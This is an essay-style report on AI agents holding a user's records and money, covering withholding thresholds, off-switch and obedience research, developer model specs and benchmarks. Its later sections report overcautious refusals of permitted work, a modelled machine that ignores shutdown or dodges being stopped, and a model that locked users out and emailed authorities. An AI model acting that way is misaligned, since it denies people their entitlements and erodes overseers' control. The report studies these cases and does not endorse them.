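Some doctors think the test is too strict about emotional harm. AMGA, an association of medical groups, wants clinicians to be able to delay sensitive results for up to 72 hours so that they can explain them with compassion. A woman who learns from her phone on a Friday night that she has cancer, and can't reach her doctor until Monday, might wish the result had been delayed, or she might want the whole weekend to read about treatments. Patients can already ask for a delay, and ONC's *Can an actor grant a patient’s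 request to delay the release* advises that a clinic would probably not be blocking information by agreeing. An AI agent could ask its principal before a test whether she wants to see the result alone, which would protect her without anyone having to guess how she will feel.

The health rules probably don't bind Ruth's agent. Pennic reports that the new HIPAA rule defines a *personal health application* as a consumer's app that neither a covered entity nor its contractor manages, and an agent that collects Ruth's records for her looks much like one. Her HIPAA right to a copy is a right against the clinics. The company still owes her whatever it promised in its contract, and it should not treat the gap in the rules as permission to withhold her records. Even a hospital has to meet all six conditions before it relies on this exception, and a software company has less reason than the hospital's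 doctors to trust its judgement about her health.

The government has considered mentioning AI agents in these rules, but only to help them get records. A December 2025 proposal would have made clear that "access" and "use" include automated means such as "autonomous AI systems", according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. That would have made it harder for a clinic to refuse a request from Ruth's agent for her file. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that the department postponed the information-blocking proposals in October. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), amends other parts of the regulations.

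The agent can keep its own copy of the medical file, so it can send Ruth another if she deletes hers in a panic. The main danger is that the wrong person, such as her son, will read it, because that can't be undone. The agent should therefore be careful where it sends the file, and then send all of it. If her doctor wants to hold back a page, the agent should still give her the list of her medicines and allergies, because a doctor in another town might otherwise prescribe something dangerous.

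### Keeping a database until the client pays

A company might also want to keep Ruth's file because she owes it money. A garage can keep a car until the customer pays for the repair, under a right called a *possessory lien*. CMS's *Tangible vs intangible* explains that English law has generally allowed such liens only over physical things. Companies that store data have tried to get the same right. According to Gowling WLG's *I want my data back*, a supplier that is losing a client often keeps the client's data to get a disputed bill paid or to charge for moving the data elsewhere.

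In *Your Response Ltd v Datateam Business Media Ltd* (2014), the English Court of Appeal ruled that a supplier had no lien over a customer's database. Your Response managed the subscriber database of Datateam, a magazine publisher, and argued that it could keep the database until Datateam paid its fees. Pinsent Masons reports that the judges rejected this because a possessory lien requires possession, and Your Response could control electronic information but not possess it. The judges accepted that extending property rights to keep up with technology could be beneficial, but they would not reinterpret the existing law to do it.

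The ruling helps Ruth because an English company could not claim an ordinary lien over her medical file for unpaid subscription fees, although it might try to write a similar right into its contract. But bailment also depends on possession, so an English court would probably not treat the company as a bailee of the file. Conversion would also be difficult to prove, since the House of Lords declined in *OBG v Allan* (2007) to extend it to intangible rights. Much of the case for returning cars on demand relied on the threat of a conversion suit, which an English company that kept only Ruth's data would have little reason to fear. She would have to rely on her contract or on her right under data-protection law to a copy of her personal data.

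New York's highest court was more generous in *Thyroff v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co.* (2007). Louis Thyroff sold insurance for Nationwide and kept his personal emails and customer records on a computer system he leased from the company. When Nationwide ended their agreement, it took back the computers and he lost access to his data. The court allowed a claim for conversion because it saw no good reason to treat electronic records differently from the same records on paper. Ruth would have a stronger claim to her file in New York than in England.

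Cryptocurrency is more like a watch than a database is, because once one person has spent a coin, nobody else can spend it. Britain's Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 confirms that a digital thing can be property even if it is neither a physical object nor a legal claim against someone, but leaves the courts to decide which things qualify and what rights their owners have. Passwords fit property law worst, and Ruth's claim to hers would probably depend on what the company agreed to do for her. The company should promise in its contract to restore her access to every account whose password it changes, and say how quickly.

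## How sure a custodian must be before it withholds

A doctor who withholds a medical record must think it reasonably likely that access would endanger someone, and an American broker needs a reasonable belief before holding a payment. Neither rule specifies a probability. How sure an AI custodian must be depends on what it plans to do. If it thinks there is a one in twenty chance that a fraudster is behind a request, it has good reason to call the customer, but not to keep her savings for a month.

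### The threshold formula

The calculation uses four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that releasing the thing will do harm.
- *H* is the size of that harm.
- *e* is the share of the harm that withholding would prevent.
- *C* is the cost of withholding when a release would have been harmless.

If the agent releases the thing, the expected harm is *pH*. If it withholds, some of the harm happens anyway, which comes to *p*(1 − *e*)*H* on average, and there is a chance of 1 − *p* that the agent has imposed the cost *C* for nothing. Withholding is better when

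*p*(1 − *e*)*H* + (1 − *p*)*C* < *pH*

which simplifies to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *eH*)

Doctors use the same reasoning to decide when to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, trace it to Pauker and Kassirer, who compared the benefit of treating a sick patient with the harm of treating a healthy one. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. A doctor may treat malaria on a fairly weak suspicion, because the disease can kill quickly, but will want to be nearly certain that a patient has cancer before starting chemotherapy.

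In an invented example, a customer asks her agent to send $40,000 to a new account, and she will lose all of it if the request results from a scam. Refusing would prevent half of the expected loss, or $20,000 (*e* = 0.5), since some victims will borrow money and pay the fraudster anyway. But if the request is honest, refusing costs her $5,000, perhaps through a lost house deposit. The threshold is 5,000 / (5,000 + 20,000), so the agent should refuse only if it thinks the chance of a scam is above 20%.

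A one-day hold might prevent only a quarter of the loss, because many victims will still believe the fraudster tomorrow. But it costs an honest customer much less, say $100. The threshold is then 100 / (100 + 10,000), or about 1%.

An agent that puts the chance of a scam at 25% should still choose the hold. Refusing is better than sending the money at that level, but the hold is better than either. Compared with the hold, a refusal saves a victim another $10,000 and costs an honest customer another $4,900, so refusing is better only when the chance of a scam is above about 33%.

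The agent must also define *p* and *H* consistently. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn doctors against double counting, which happens when the same outcome enters both the probability and the harm. Suppose 10% of requests like this one are scams, and banks recover the money in four scams out of ten. The agent can use a 10% chance of losing $24,000 on average, or a 6% chance of losing the full $40,000. If it combines 6% with $24,000, it counts the recoveries twice and will release the money too readily.

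### Most flagged transfers are honest

An agent can't determine *p* from a warning alone. Suppose that one transfer in 1,000 is a scam, and that a detector catches 90% of scams and wrongly flags 2% of honest transfers. Only about 4.3% of flagged transfers would be scams, although most people would guess that a flagged transfer is probably a scam. In a million transfers, the detector would flag 900 of the 1,000 scams and 19,980 of the 999,000 honest transfers.

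That is enough for the one-day hold and far too little for a refusal. If every transfer is for $40,000, the totals for the flagged ones are as follows:

| | One-day hold | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | About 1% | 20% |
| Loss prevented in 900 scams | $9 million | $18 million |
| Cost to 19,980 honest customers | $2 million | $99.9 million |

The detector is still useful. If the agent held all one million transfers for a day, it would prevent $10 million of losses but cost honest customers $99.9 million.

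A detector that raises fewer false alarms usually misses more fraud. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) reports a system that wrongly flagged 190 of 114,044 honest transactions but caught only 1,141 of 4,064 frauds. About 86% of its flags were right, which would easily justify a refusal in the example. But about one in 29 transactions in the test data was fraudulent. If fraud were one in 1,000 and the system's error rates stayed the same, only about 14% of its flags would be right. A company buying a detector should therefore ask how common fraud was in the data used to measure its advertised accuracy.

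The agent can also use a hold to get better evidence. Suppose an employee phones all 20,880 flagged customers, and something sounds wrong to him in 80% of the scams and 5% of the honest cases. He will worry about 720 victims and 999 honest customers, so about 42% of this group are being scammed. Among the customers who reassure him, the figure is about 0.9%, just below the threshold for a hold, so he should release their money at once.

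The company could now refuse the customers who worried the employee, according to the formula. Under a strict short hold, it would still pay them when the day ended. Supporters of the strict hold have a reason to accept the resulting loss, because the 42% depends on the employee being as good a judge as the company assumes. If he is worried by 20% of honest customers instead of 5%, the figure falls to about 15%, and refusing to pay does more harm than good.

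Phone calls cost money too. If each review costs *R*, whether or not the request is honest, the threshold becomes (*C* + *R*) / (*C* + *eH*). A $30 review raises the threshold for holding a $40,000 transfer only from 1% to 1.3%, but no suspicion could justify spending $30 to protect a $5 payment. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) examines AI agents whose median payment is $0.007. At $1 per human review, the fraud checks on its test payments cost $138 and protected $18. It concludes that it makes sense for a person to review an agent once enough evidence has built up against it, but not to review each payment. For agents that spend whole dollars, reviewing each flagged payment is affordable.

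### What the formula leaves out

A doctor whose suspicion passes the threshold offers treatment that the patient can decline, but a custodian that withholds gives the principal no such choice. The formula includes only the harm the delay causes her, not the wrong of overriding her.

One could try to include that wrong by assigning it a dollar value, say $10,000 per refusal. The threshold then depends on whom a refusal wrongs. A soft paternalist would say it wrongs only honest customers, because a fraud victim never really chose to pay a thief. Adding the $10,000 only for honest customers raises the threshold from 20% to about 43%. Others think an agent wrongs a competent adult whenever it overrules her, even if she has been deceived. They would add the $10,000 in every case, which raises the threshold to 60%. If they think the wrong outweighs any loss a refusal could prevent, the threshold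 is never reached, and their view amounts to return on demand.

Even the decision to use a one-day hold depends on this judgement. If a hold wrongs everyone it delays and the wrong is worth more than about $335, the agent should not hold the flagged transfers. Nobody can measure such a wrong exactly, but a company that leaves it out is treating it as zero.

The formula also adds up harms to different people as if one person bore them all. In the example, the hold delays about 22 honest customers for every victim it protects. A company could compensate those customers by paying them $100 each, which would cost $2 million, much less than the $9 million the hold saves.

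An average of $100 can also include a few people who lose far more. For a woman who has to get away from her son tonight, a hold might do harm equivalent to $20,000, which would raise the threshold to 67%. Releasing part of the money can reduce the harm. Suppose that holding all $40,000 would cost a customer $1,000 because she couldn't pay for a hotel. The threshold would be about 9%, so the agent should not hold a typical flagged transfer. If the agent gives her $2,000 immediately and the cost of holding the rest falls to $100, the threshold returns to about 1%.

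Who decides which losses count also matters. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system in use at Amazon that decides which orders to pass and which to investigate. It weighs the chance of fraud against the value of the order, the profit margin, the price of an investigation and the "cost of friction", meaning the future business Amazon loses when it wrongly investigates a customer. This is sensible for a shop, but an AI company that copied it would count Ruth's night in her son's house as a loss only if she cancelled her subscription afterwards.

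When the harm falls on a third person, an agent following the formula can end up withholding from someone who is acting within her rights. The woman who planned to buy the house next door and end a family's tenancy had told her agent about the plan, so *p* is close to 1. If the family stood to lose more than she did, an agent following the formula would keep her money. An agent should therefore use the formula only after establishing that the harm is of a kind that could justify withholding.

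Finally, the formula treats *p* as fixed, but people change what they say once they know how an agent will react. Butler and colleagues note that fraudsters probe a system for gaps and then cluster just below the level that triggers an investigation. The researchers' system therefore gives more weight to recent frauds near that level. In the invented example, the hold would remain worthwhile as long as the detector caught at least about one scam in five.

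Honest people may also change what they tell an agent once they know it can withhold. A man who learns that an agent withheld his friend's money after the friend mentioned feeling hopeless may stop telling his own agent how he feels. His agent then loses the chance to put him in touch with somebody who could help, and the formula doesn't count that loss.

### When a machine has reason to defer

AI researchers have studied the related question of when a machine designed to help someone should act on its own judgement and when it should let that person decide. Their models are theoretical and describe idealised players, and nobody has tested them on a custodian holding a customer's savings.

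*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known model, in which a robot is considering an action whose value to a person may be positive or negative. Only the person knows this value. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off (which has a value of zero), or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) retells an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel, and estimates that the value to her is between −40 and 60, with every value in that range equally likely. If Rob books without asking, the expected value is 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice will approve, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance that she will say no, which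 is worth zero. The expected value of asking is therefore 18.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the person always chooses what is best for her, waiting for her decision is never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off, and it is strictly better if the action might be either good or bad. The robot lets her switch it off because her decision is evidence about what she wants, so it doesn't need an instinct to obey.

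In Ruth's case, the agent could simply withhold her savings, or it could tell her why it wants to and let her decide. The theorem favours telling her and then doing as she asks, which is what supporters of return on demand recommend. But the theorem assumes that Ruth makes no mistakes about her own interests, and anyone who wants to withhold her money for her own good rejects that assumption.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drop the assumption in the second half of their paper. They suppose that the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², so *μ* is its best guess and *σ*² measures its uncertainty. They find that the robot should wait for the person only if

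|*μ*| × P(correction) / *σ*² < E[*π*′]

P(correction) is the chance that the person will overrule the robot's best guess. Here *π* is the probability that she allows the action, given its true value to her, and E[*π*′] is the average rate at which this probability rises with that value. E[*π*′] roughly measures how well her decisions follow her interests.

The left side gets smaller as the robot becomes less certain, so an uncertain robot has more reason to wait. The right side gets smaller as the person's choices become more random. If she decides by tossing a coin, the right side is zero, and a robot that favours either option should ignore her. The same thing happens if she is rational but the robot believes she isn't, because the robot can act only on its beliefs. So doubt about the principal's judgement undermines the earlier result. In the paper's example, a self-driving car is taking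 an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and it would be irresponsible to show him a big red off switch.

An agent will discount Ruth's objections, as it would a toddler's, if it suspects a fraudster of dictating her messages or wrongly thinks she is confused. It can't use the inequality to work out which case it is in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an overconfident agent is hard to correct, but making the agent very uncertain isn't a complete solution, because an underconfident agent does little useful work.

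Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) do not use the bell curve in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, and they derive a simpler rule. The machine should act without permission if it expects to lose more from the person wrongly forbidding good actions than it would gain from her rightly forbidding bad ones.

This comparison applies to the 20,880 flagged transfers. Suppose the agent first warns every customer, and all the honest ones and half of the 900 victims still want to pay. Holding all of their transfers would prevent $4.5 million of losses and cost honest customers $2 million, so the agent should hold them despite the objections. But if the warning persuaded nine in ten victims not to pay, the hold would prevent only $900,000 of losses at the same cost, and the agent should let the customers pay. Holding stops being worthwhile once the warning persuades about 700 victims.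 Refusing the transfers, rather than holding them, would be a bad policy in either case because it would cost honest customers $99.9 million.

A good warning therefore makes it harder to justify overriding the people who ignore it, because fewer of them are victims.

### When disobedience helps

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who repeatedly gives a robot orders, some of which aren't best for her. An obedient robot follows every order. A second kind of robot uses all her orders so far to estimate what she values, then does what seems best by that estimate.

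If its model of the person is right, a robot that acts on its estimate of what she wants does at least as well on average as one that always obeys her. The two behave identically only if she is perfectly rational. The estimating robot has to disobey sometimes to do better. It gains most in the long run when she makes many mistakes, but it also learns more slowly then because her orders are poor evidence of what she wants.

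Even with two years of Ruth's payments, an agent could have the wrong model of what she cares about. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots with wrong models. When the model left out some of the things the person cared about, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant things as well as the right ones, the robot obeyed more than necessary but still did better than a fully obedient one.

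Ruth's agent may have learned that she cares about low fees, paying her rent on time and keeping some savings. If it hasn't learned that she is afraid of her son, moving $84,000 at eleven at night will look like a mistake by every standard it has, and this gap in its understanding of her will make it more confident that she is wrong.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for such gaps. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, ten orders in their simulations, while working out what it would have done on its own. A robot of the type they recommend should nearly always agree with a person's first order, so if it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it goes on obeying. The robot with this test did better than the one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

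An AI company could run a similar test by having its agent carry out every request but record the ones it would have refused, then asking the customers about those later. The test would show whether the agent understands ordinary requests, but it might reveal little about a crisis, since Ruth has probably never fled from her son before. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders but should for now "err on the side of obedience".

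Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that errors of this kind also undermine the off-switch result. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game. In his example, there is a 10% chance that a programming mistake has reversed a sign in the machine's model of what the person values, and the machine doesn't allow for this possibility. In half of those cases it ignores an order to shut down and she loses 50 units. The most she can gain in any case is 2 units, so on average she loses, whatever orders she gives.

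The shutdown order fails because the machine evaluates it with the same faulty values that made it necessary. Carey then considers a machine with a hard-coded rule to stop on command, and finds that the person can expect to gain 0.9 units. For an AI custodian, the equivalent would be a separate program that releases Ruth's money when a hold ends, whatever the agent decides. But Carey also shows that the losses can return if the machine finds a way to avoid situations where the person can stop it. An agent that couldn't extend a hold might move Ruth's savings, before she asked for them, into an account that requires ninety days' notice for withdrawals. The company would have to prevent that too.

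### When the person's answer may be misleading

In the off-switch game, Rob learns what Alice really wants. Neth points out that a real machine might mishear her, and that people also lie, deceive themselves or have strategic reasons to mislead. He changes the example so that Rob is 90% sure Alice would like the hotel, and its value to her is anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is always accurate. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better by not asking.

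Rob could still listen to Alice's answer and then ignore it. Neth uses this possibility to distinguish learning from deferring, which the original result conflates. An agent could ask Ruth questions, take her answers into account and still withhold her savings.

Fraudsters coach their victims, so Ruth's agent can reasonably expect misleading answers much more often than 1.2% of the time. That seems to favour withholding, but the result also depends on how confident Rob was before it asked. Neth objects that the off-switch game was meant to keep people safe even if a machine started with strange beliefs about them, and that those beliefs matter again once answers can mislead. An agent that starts out thinking that old people who write badly are usually confused will find a reason to discount almost anything Ruth says.

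Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find that a person has no incentive to lie about her preferences, even if she makes mistakes. In their model the robot's only aim is to give her what she prefers, so lying would make its help worse. This result doesn't carry over to an agent that may withhold things. If Ruth expects the custodian to keep her money once it learns that she is leaving home, she has a good reason to say the money is for a new roof. The power to withhold can therefore lead people to give misleading answers, which then seem to justify withholding.

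*Human Control* (2023) proves that this kind of machine reliably shuts down when it should if four conditions hold. One is that the machine knows what the person has observed, but Ruth's agent cannot see who is in the room with her. Another is that the person never asks for a shutdown when none is needed, but principals often ask for their things back without needing them, as they are entitled to do.

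### When only the agent can see the danger

A guide dog refuses to lead its handler into the road if a car is coming. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, wants AI systems to be able to do the same. In her five steps, the agent keeps a standing goal such as the handler's safety, works out what the handler wants now, infers how he plans to get it, checks the plan against both goals, and mediates if they conflict. It can mediate by suggesting another route or asking what he meant, and it overrides him only if necessary.

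The dog easily meets the threshold. It can see the car, the harm could be fatal, and waiting at the kerb delays the handler by a few seconds. The strongest reason for letting the dog act alone is that it knows something the handler doesn't and has no way to explain it.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows how much depends on such private knowledge. In its example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files. The code suits either the old or the new version of an operating system, and only the assistant knows which. Only the person knows which version her computer runs. Code for the old version is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one, while code for the new version is worth −5 on the old system and 5 on the new one. All four combinations are equally likely.

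If the assistant always waits for permission, the pair's average payoff is at most 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant waits only with the new code and runs the old code without asking, since the old code can do little damage. So the assistant should not always defer, even to a perfectly rational person. Garber and colleagues also find that giving the person more information can sometimes make the assistant defer to her less.

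But the result changes if the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, because the person can then safely make the whole decision. Ruth's agent can do this, since it can tell her exactly what is concerning about her request. Its private knowledge is therefore a reason to warn her, and becomes a reason to override her only if the warning can't get through.

The person entitled to the asset must also take the warning seriously. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives an example in which a warehouse robot detects a broken shelf bracket that its operator can't see. Lifting the top item is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a fault, which makes the lift worth 49 on average, so if the robot only asks for permission, she will say yes. The robot predicts this and lifts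 the item without asking, and the shelf collapses.

If the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator will stop the lift when asked. Each question costs 100, so the robot should ask only if there is more than about a 12% chance (100/840) that the operator is someone who would want to stop.

An agent that put the same fraud warning on every transfer would teach its customers to click past it. Even if it warned only about the flagged transfers in the invented example, about 96 of every 100 warnings would go to honest customers. It would do better to give the specific reason for its concern, for example that the customer says she is paying her bank but the account belongs to a stranger. An honest customer could then correct a mistake in one sentence, and a victim would have a fact to check with someone other than the caller.

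## How well AI systems can be trusted with the decision

An agent with a good rule about withholding can still do harm if it misreads the situation, or if somebody talks it out of the rule. The companies that build AI models publish documents on how they want the models to behave, and researchers have tested what the models do. Hardly any of this work was about a customer's savings, so most of it applies only indirectly to Ruth's agent.

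### What developers tell their models

The October version of OpenAI's Model Spec relies on faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI calls the first the foundation. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) explains that the model should understand what people actually want instead of following their instructions word for word.

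A model could easily treat that as permission to overrule people, and OpenAI tries to prevent this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. OpenAI's model, GPT, may tell a user about consequences she has overlooked and help her think again, for instance before she sends an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what she might decide as a decision she has made. In Ruth's case, GPT would mention the risk of fraud, ask whether she wanted to wait, and then do as she said.

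OpenAI also doesn't want GPT to protect the world on its own initiative. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one that models should pursue autonomously. OpenAI wants them to follow a *chain of command*, in which OpenAI sets the limits, companies that build products on GPT give instructions within those limits, and users give instructions within what those companies allow.

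This chain makes Ruth's position weaker than the warning about paternalism suggests. If the company behind her agent told GPT to delay every large transfer for a week, GPT would have a reason to obey the company over Ruth. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) defended giving these companies wide latitude by arguing that those with overly restrictive rules would be less competitive. That argument works for a chatbot, because a dissatisfied user can quickly switch to another one, but Ruth can't switch while the agent still has her savings.

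The 2025 version also had the model default to inaction if two of OpenAI's highest rules conflicted. This is a cautious choice for most software, but when a sole custodian does nothing, it is withholding. OpenAI asked for extra care with steps that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a file or sending an email, and a payment of $84,000 is also hard to reverse. But if Ruth misses her only chance to leave the house, the agent can't reverse that either. Mowshowitz finds the chain of command fundamentally unchanged in the new version, though OpenAI has made the control of side effects a default that users can override.

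In the January 2026 text of *Claude's Constitution*, a document used to train its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions that are theirs to make. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. When Claude disagrees with a request, it should raise concerns, ask for clarification or decline rather than take drastic action on its own. It should also consider pausing for human confirmation just before a destructive step.

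Claude must refuse openly, according to the passages of its constitution that Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. It may keep its reasons to itself, but it must make clear that it isn't helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector", and it must not give deliberately poor help while implying that this is its best. An agent that told Ruth her transfer was "still processing" while it waited for her to calm down would break this rule.

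An AI custodian that refuses to release money still controls it, unlike a conscientious objector, who hands in his rifle when he refuses to fight. Anthropic wants users to know what Claude won't do so that they can look for help elsewhere. That protects someone who wants an essay written but does little for someone whose money only Claude can move. Claude's freedom to keep its reasons private is also harder to accept when it is a custodian, because people can't correct a mistake about themselves if they don't know what it is.

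Both companies' positions are closest to the view that an AI custodian should give a warning and then return what the person asks for, except in cases of serious harm to others. For example, neither company would want its model to give the man the code to his gun safe after he has said he will shoot his brother.

Microsoft puts more weight on human control. Its 37-page draft code of conduct, published in September, should guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026).

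That rule's effect on Ruth depends on which task the agent fails. If its task is to send her money and a rule requires a human to approve large payments, she has to wait. If its task is to protect her savings and a rule entitles her to withdraw them, failing means letting her withdraw them. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* therefore comes closest to supporting a hold while a human decides, but a hold also needs an end date, and someone has to specify whether the human in control is Ruth or an employee.

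None of the three companies appears to have written a rule on returning what a user owns. Their documents treat a model mainly as something that performs tasks, and a refusal as leaving the user's situation unchanged. A developer could fill this gap with two rules. A model with sole control of a user's property should treat a refusal to return it as an action against the user, and a model should never acquire sole control without telling the user.

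### How closely models follow the documents

Developers concede that their models can fall short of the standards set for them. Constantin reports that OpenAI said publicly in October that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Anthropic warns in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to its ideals.

*SpecEval* (2025) measured how far an earlier generation of AI models fell short of their developers' own rules. It took more than 100 statements from the developers' documents, generated prompts to test each one, and had each developer's own models judge the answers. This is a lenient standard, since a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules when that developer's models are the judge. Across 16 models from six developers, it found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

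Companies have replaced those models, so the figure is weak evidence of today's rates, but it does show why a sentence in a published document can't safeguard anyone's savings. Mowshowitz also argues that many of the October Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases. Ruth's request is difficult because the considerations OpenAI lists, such as her intentions, her agency and the harm she may suffer, support different decisions until somebody finds out who is telling her what to type.

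### Recognising scams and people in crisis

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Fraud-R1*, tested 15 models on 8,564 fraud cases drawn from phishing messages, fake job advertisements, social media and news reports. As in real fraud, each attempt took several rounds, with the fraudster building credibility, then creating urgency, then playing on emotion. The models had considerable trouble resisting, especially when the fraud involved a fake job or when they were playing a particular person instead of a general assistant. Their performance also differed markedly between English and Chinese, the two languages tested.

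All the test cases were frauds, so a model that treated every message as a scam would have scored perfectly. Setting a custodian's threshold for holding transfers requires its false alarm rate, because most of the transfers it flags will be honest. The test also put the model in the victim's place, whereas Ruth's agent has to notice that someone else is deceiving Ruth. The fraudster never joins their conversation, though he may have dictated the messages the agent receives.

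The evidence on people in crisis is better, though it too comes mainly from 2025. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, had 13 clinicians grade 30 questions about suicide by how dangerous a direct answer would be. They then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude always directly answered the lowest-risk questions and never directly answered the highest-risk ones. For the questions in between, the chatbots did not reliably distinguish one level of risk from another.

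A custodian would have to use its judgement in that middle range. The danger is plain when a man writes that he is going to kill himself and asks for the code to his pill cabinet. It is less clear whether Ruth is in danger, because she has only written some short, misspelt messages and asked for her things.

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) looked at less explicit signs. In one prompt, a person mentions losing a job and then asks an ordinary factual question that would alarm a therapist. Some chatbots sympathised about the job and answered the question. The models they tested responded inappropriately to such symptoms about a fifth of the time or more, compared with 7% of the time for human therapists.

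Developers have since worked on this. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of a set of hard conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. The company chose the conversations and defined good behaviour itself. It also graded only what the model wrote, so the results don't show whether a model that responds tactfully and gives a helpline number would release the person's savings.

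Together, these results support letting an agent look for warning signs and ask Ruth whether she is safe, since an unnecessary question would take only half a minute of her time. They give much less support to letting it refuse her, because it would be acting on the ambiguous signs that models interpret least accurately.

### Refusing harmless requests

Early chatbots often refused requests because they contained an alarming word. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built a test for this called *XSTest*, with 250 safe questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Meta's Llama 2, with its original safety instructions, fully refused 38% of them.

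Developers have greatly reduced this kind of error, partly because users complained. But an agent makes it in a different form. It may correctly identify a request as harmless and still refuse because it's unclear whether it has permission.

*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) comes closer to Ruth's situation than any chatbot test. Greenwood gave a model a written contract that made it the user's fiduciary, and a file of the user's authorisations that listed spending limits, approved vendors and exclusions. He tested it in 47 scenarios, 40 with consumers and seven with businesses. Simple programs checked the clear-cut duties, such as giving the user a chance to confirm a transaction, and a second model judged whether each response fulfilled the agent's duties as a whole.

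The agent passed every check on confirmation. On the overall judgement, it passed all seven business scenarios and 33 of the 40 consumer ones. Greenwood noticed one kind of failure in which the agent refused to do things the user had authorised, citing doubts about its authority that nothing in the scenario justified.

He ran the test in April 2026 on gpt-4o-mini, a small and by then old model, so a current one may well do better. The sample was also small. With 40 scenarios, a pass rate of 82.5% is compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 91%, and the check on whether vendor payments had influenced the agent applied to only two of the consumer scenarios.

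Greenwood tested loyalty by telling the model in writing what loyalty required, and in some cases the model responded by doing less for the user. A company that instructs an agent to guard Ruth's savings carefully might get the same result, and when the agent has sole control, too much caution would harm her far more than it harmed anyone in his scenarios. His set-up resembles an advance arrangement. If an agent raises unfounded doubts even when it has the user's written permissions, a company shouldn't expect it to do better with a vague instruction to act in her interests.

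### Leaving the decision to the user

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on *HumanAgencyBench*, which measures how far an assistant supports people's control over their own lives. They used language models to write many user messages and grade the replies. The tests cover six behaviors, including asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to users, and not trying to manipulate their values.

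Support was low to moderate overall and varied widely between developers. Anthropic's models did best on the whole but worst at avoiding manipulation of the user's values. A custodian could easily combine those tendencies, telling Ruth that the decision was hers and then pressing its own view of family loyalty on her until she gave up the idea of leaving her son.

More capable models did not consistently do better, so the problem may not disappear as models improve. A stronger model will probably be better at spotting a fraudulent account number, but whether it lets Ruth decide once she has heard the warning depends more on what its developer trained it to do. The benchmark can't settle that for property, because its models only talk. A woman whose assistant advises her too forcefully about a flat can still ignore the advice and rent the flat.

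### Acting against the user

The best-known example of a model acting against its users comes from Anthropic's own tests. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) describes simulated workplaces where Opus 4's users were committing serious wrongdoing. If the model could run commands on a computer and its instructions included something like "take initiative", it frequently took bold action, sometimes locking users out of systems it had access to or sending mass emails to journalists and law enforcement.

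In the example Anthropic published, the model was working at a pharmaceutical company and found evidence of falsified clinical trial data, so it wrote to the American drug regulator. Its instructions had encouraged it to act on its conscience. Anthropic did not report how often the lockouts happened, but said earlier models had done similar things less readily. It advised users to be careful with instructions that invite bold action, and warned that the model could act wrongly if it had incomplete or misleading information.

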